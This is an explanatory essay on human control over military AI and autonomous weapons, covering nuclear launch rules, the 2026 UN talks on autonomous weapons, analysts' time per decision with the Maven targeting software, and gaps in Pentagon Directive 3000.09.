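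China has proposed a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to be banned, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China would therefore forbid only weapons that hardly any armed force would want, whereas Britain and the United States would leave much to a commander's judgment in each case.

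*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, listed all three countries among those that, as of 2023, had resisted calls to negotiate a new treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

Unlike most other weapons, American land-based nuclear missiles require two officers to act together to launch them. The controls in the underground launch centres are too far apart for one person to reach. The procedure prevents one person from launching alone, by mistake or on purpose. It also sets a minimum crew that automation cannot reduce unless the Air Force changes the rule. The rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

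Several governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In a defence law for fiscal 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. The statement carries no penalty for breaking it.

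On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, but it is not a treaty, and neither side can check the other's compliance. It covers only the decision, while the American commitment also covers the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If software had filtered the warnings and its operators had trusted it, leaders could have kept full control of the decision and still based it on false information.

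Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, may have removed one written safeguard. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the policy behind that framework "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex that might. The two-person procedures rest on separate rules, so they should be unaffected.

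The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that American and Chinese security specialists have called for agreed limits on military AI, including its use in nuclear weapons.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

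At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026, members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The decision creates no new restrictions in the meantime, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports.

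Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily, supported a binding protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

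Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the members compromised on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any member can still stop the text from becoming law.

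The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Any definition will be difficult to apply. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation which found that people had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then picked out a specific object, probably the propane tanks. Whether a person or the software chose the target therefore depends on whether the target is taken to be the station or the tanks.

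### Whether 72 seconds is enough

A person can approve every strike and still have little control if they have no time to think. Army leaders hope that units using the Maven targeting software will make 1,000 decisions an hour, and the cell that Probasco described had about 20 people. If all 20 spent the whole hour on these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

This assumes that all 20 people spend all their time making decisions, without breaks or supervisors. If two people have to check each decision, each person has 36 seconds per decision. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute, and it accepted its computer's wrong label for the aircraft.

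One good reply from supporters of the software is that it removes clerical work. If analysts once spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Drew Cukor recalled, 72 seconds of analysis would have taken 40 minutes of work. The new cell might therefore spend at least as much time thinking about each target as the old one did.

The other reply is that the 1,000 decisions include dismissals, many of which are easy. Suppose analysts dismiss 900 of the 1,000 in 10 seconds each, for example because the software has marked a bus as a missile launcher. That takes 9,000 seconds and leaves 63,000 for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes each. If they dismiss only 500 at the same speed, the other 500 get 134 seconds each.

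The average is therefore a poor measure of control. Control depends on how long people spend on the targets they choose to attack, and on what they have to decide in that time. Confirming that an object is a rocket launcher may take seconds, but the law also requires attackers to consider whether civilians are nearby and whether the harm to them would be excessive. Staff can do some of this beforehand, for example by listing hospitals that nobody may attack, but they cannot know who will be standing beside a moving truck.

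The 1,000 decisions are a goal that has not yet been reached. The pace on the first day of the war with Iran was about 42 targets an hour. At that pace, a cell of 20 people would have almost 29 minutes of one person's time for each target.

More time might not improve checking, because people may still follow the computer's advice out of automation bias. An army could measure this by mixing known errors into the targets during exercises and counting how many the analysts reject. If the software produces 1,000 targets an hour and is wrong about 5 percent of them, analysts who catch four-fifths of the errors still approve 10 wrong targets an hour. If they catch none, they approve 50, and the approval step adds only delay. No such results for Maven are public.

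### Law, policy and assurances

Officials, policies and laws all promise human control, but they differ greatly in how easily someone can withdraw the promise.

| Source of the promise | Status | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Binding on all sides in a conflict | States, mainly by treaty |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal Pentagon policy | The Pentagon |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies | The president |
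| Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines of 2021 | Memo | The Pentagon |
| British policy of 2022 | Government policy | The British government |
| US–China nuclear statement of 2024 | Political commitment | Either government |
| "Humans will always make final decisions" | Admiral Cooper's assurance | His successors and superiors |

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. They do not specifically require a person to approve each shot, and the Red Cross and others want a treaty to fill this gap.

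An internal policy can still have force because officers who ignore it risk their careers, but a memo has less. In October 2026, GAO published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their requirements did not follow the responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system in use, according to KJZZ. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

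Assurances are the weakest of these safeguards, partly because their wording is loose. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and strikes targets by itself. The official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes weapons that follow fixed rules, or if switching the gun on counts as the critical decision.

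Companies have tried to set limits by contract. Maven uses Anthropic's language model, and Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the model's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now make sure no supplier can block or alter an AI system that troops depend on.

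Congress could turn some of these policies into law. A Senate panel has approved a set of rules, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July, but both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before the rules become law.

### What the weapons rules leave out

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed craft or systems that are not weapons, such as autopilots, engine-control programs and self-closing firefighting valves, though these are the machines that replace most of a ship's crew. The directive requires a weapon's controls to show clearly what state the weapon is in, but no similar rule applied to the steering consoles that confused the crew of USS John S. McCain.

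The directive also has no rules on how many people should supervise a weapon or how tired they may be. The services must certify that operators have the right training, but one exhausted sailor at a console could meet its requirements. Separate Navy policies cover rest and workload, but captains have not always been able to follow them. Some limits on navigation are stronger. The international collision rules are binding law and require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, though lawyers disagree about whether cameras and software on an uncrewed vessel are enough.

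The targeting software Maven proposes targets and ranks weapons but does not fire anything, so its makers can describe it as a tool for people rather than a weapon. CSIS argues that software that helps decide what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If it did, the Pentagon would have to test the software and its users together, including how often users accept a wrong suggestion.

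The directive can cover a craft in one use and not in another. The Corsair boat that rescued two helicopter pilots off Oman was not covered if it was unarmed. The Corsairs that carried explosives into Bandar Abbas were probably covered if they steered themselves to the target. If people steered them all the way, they may have counted as manually guided munitions, which the directive also excludes.
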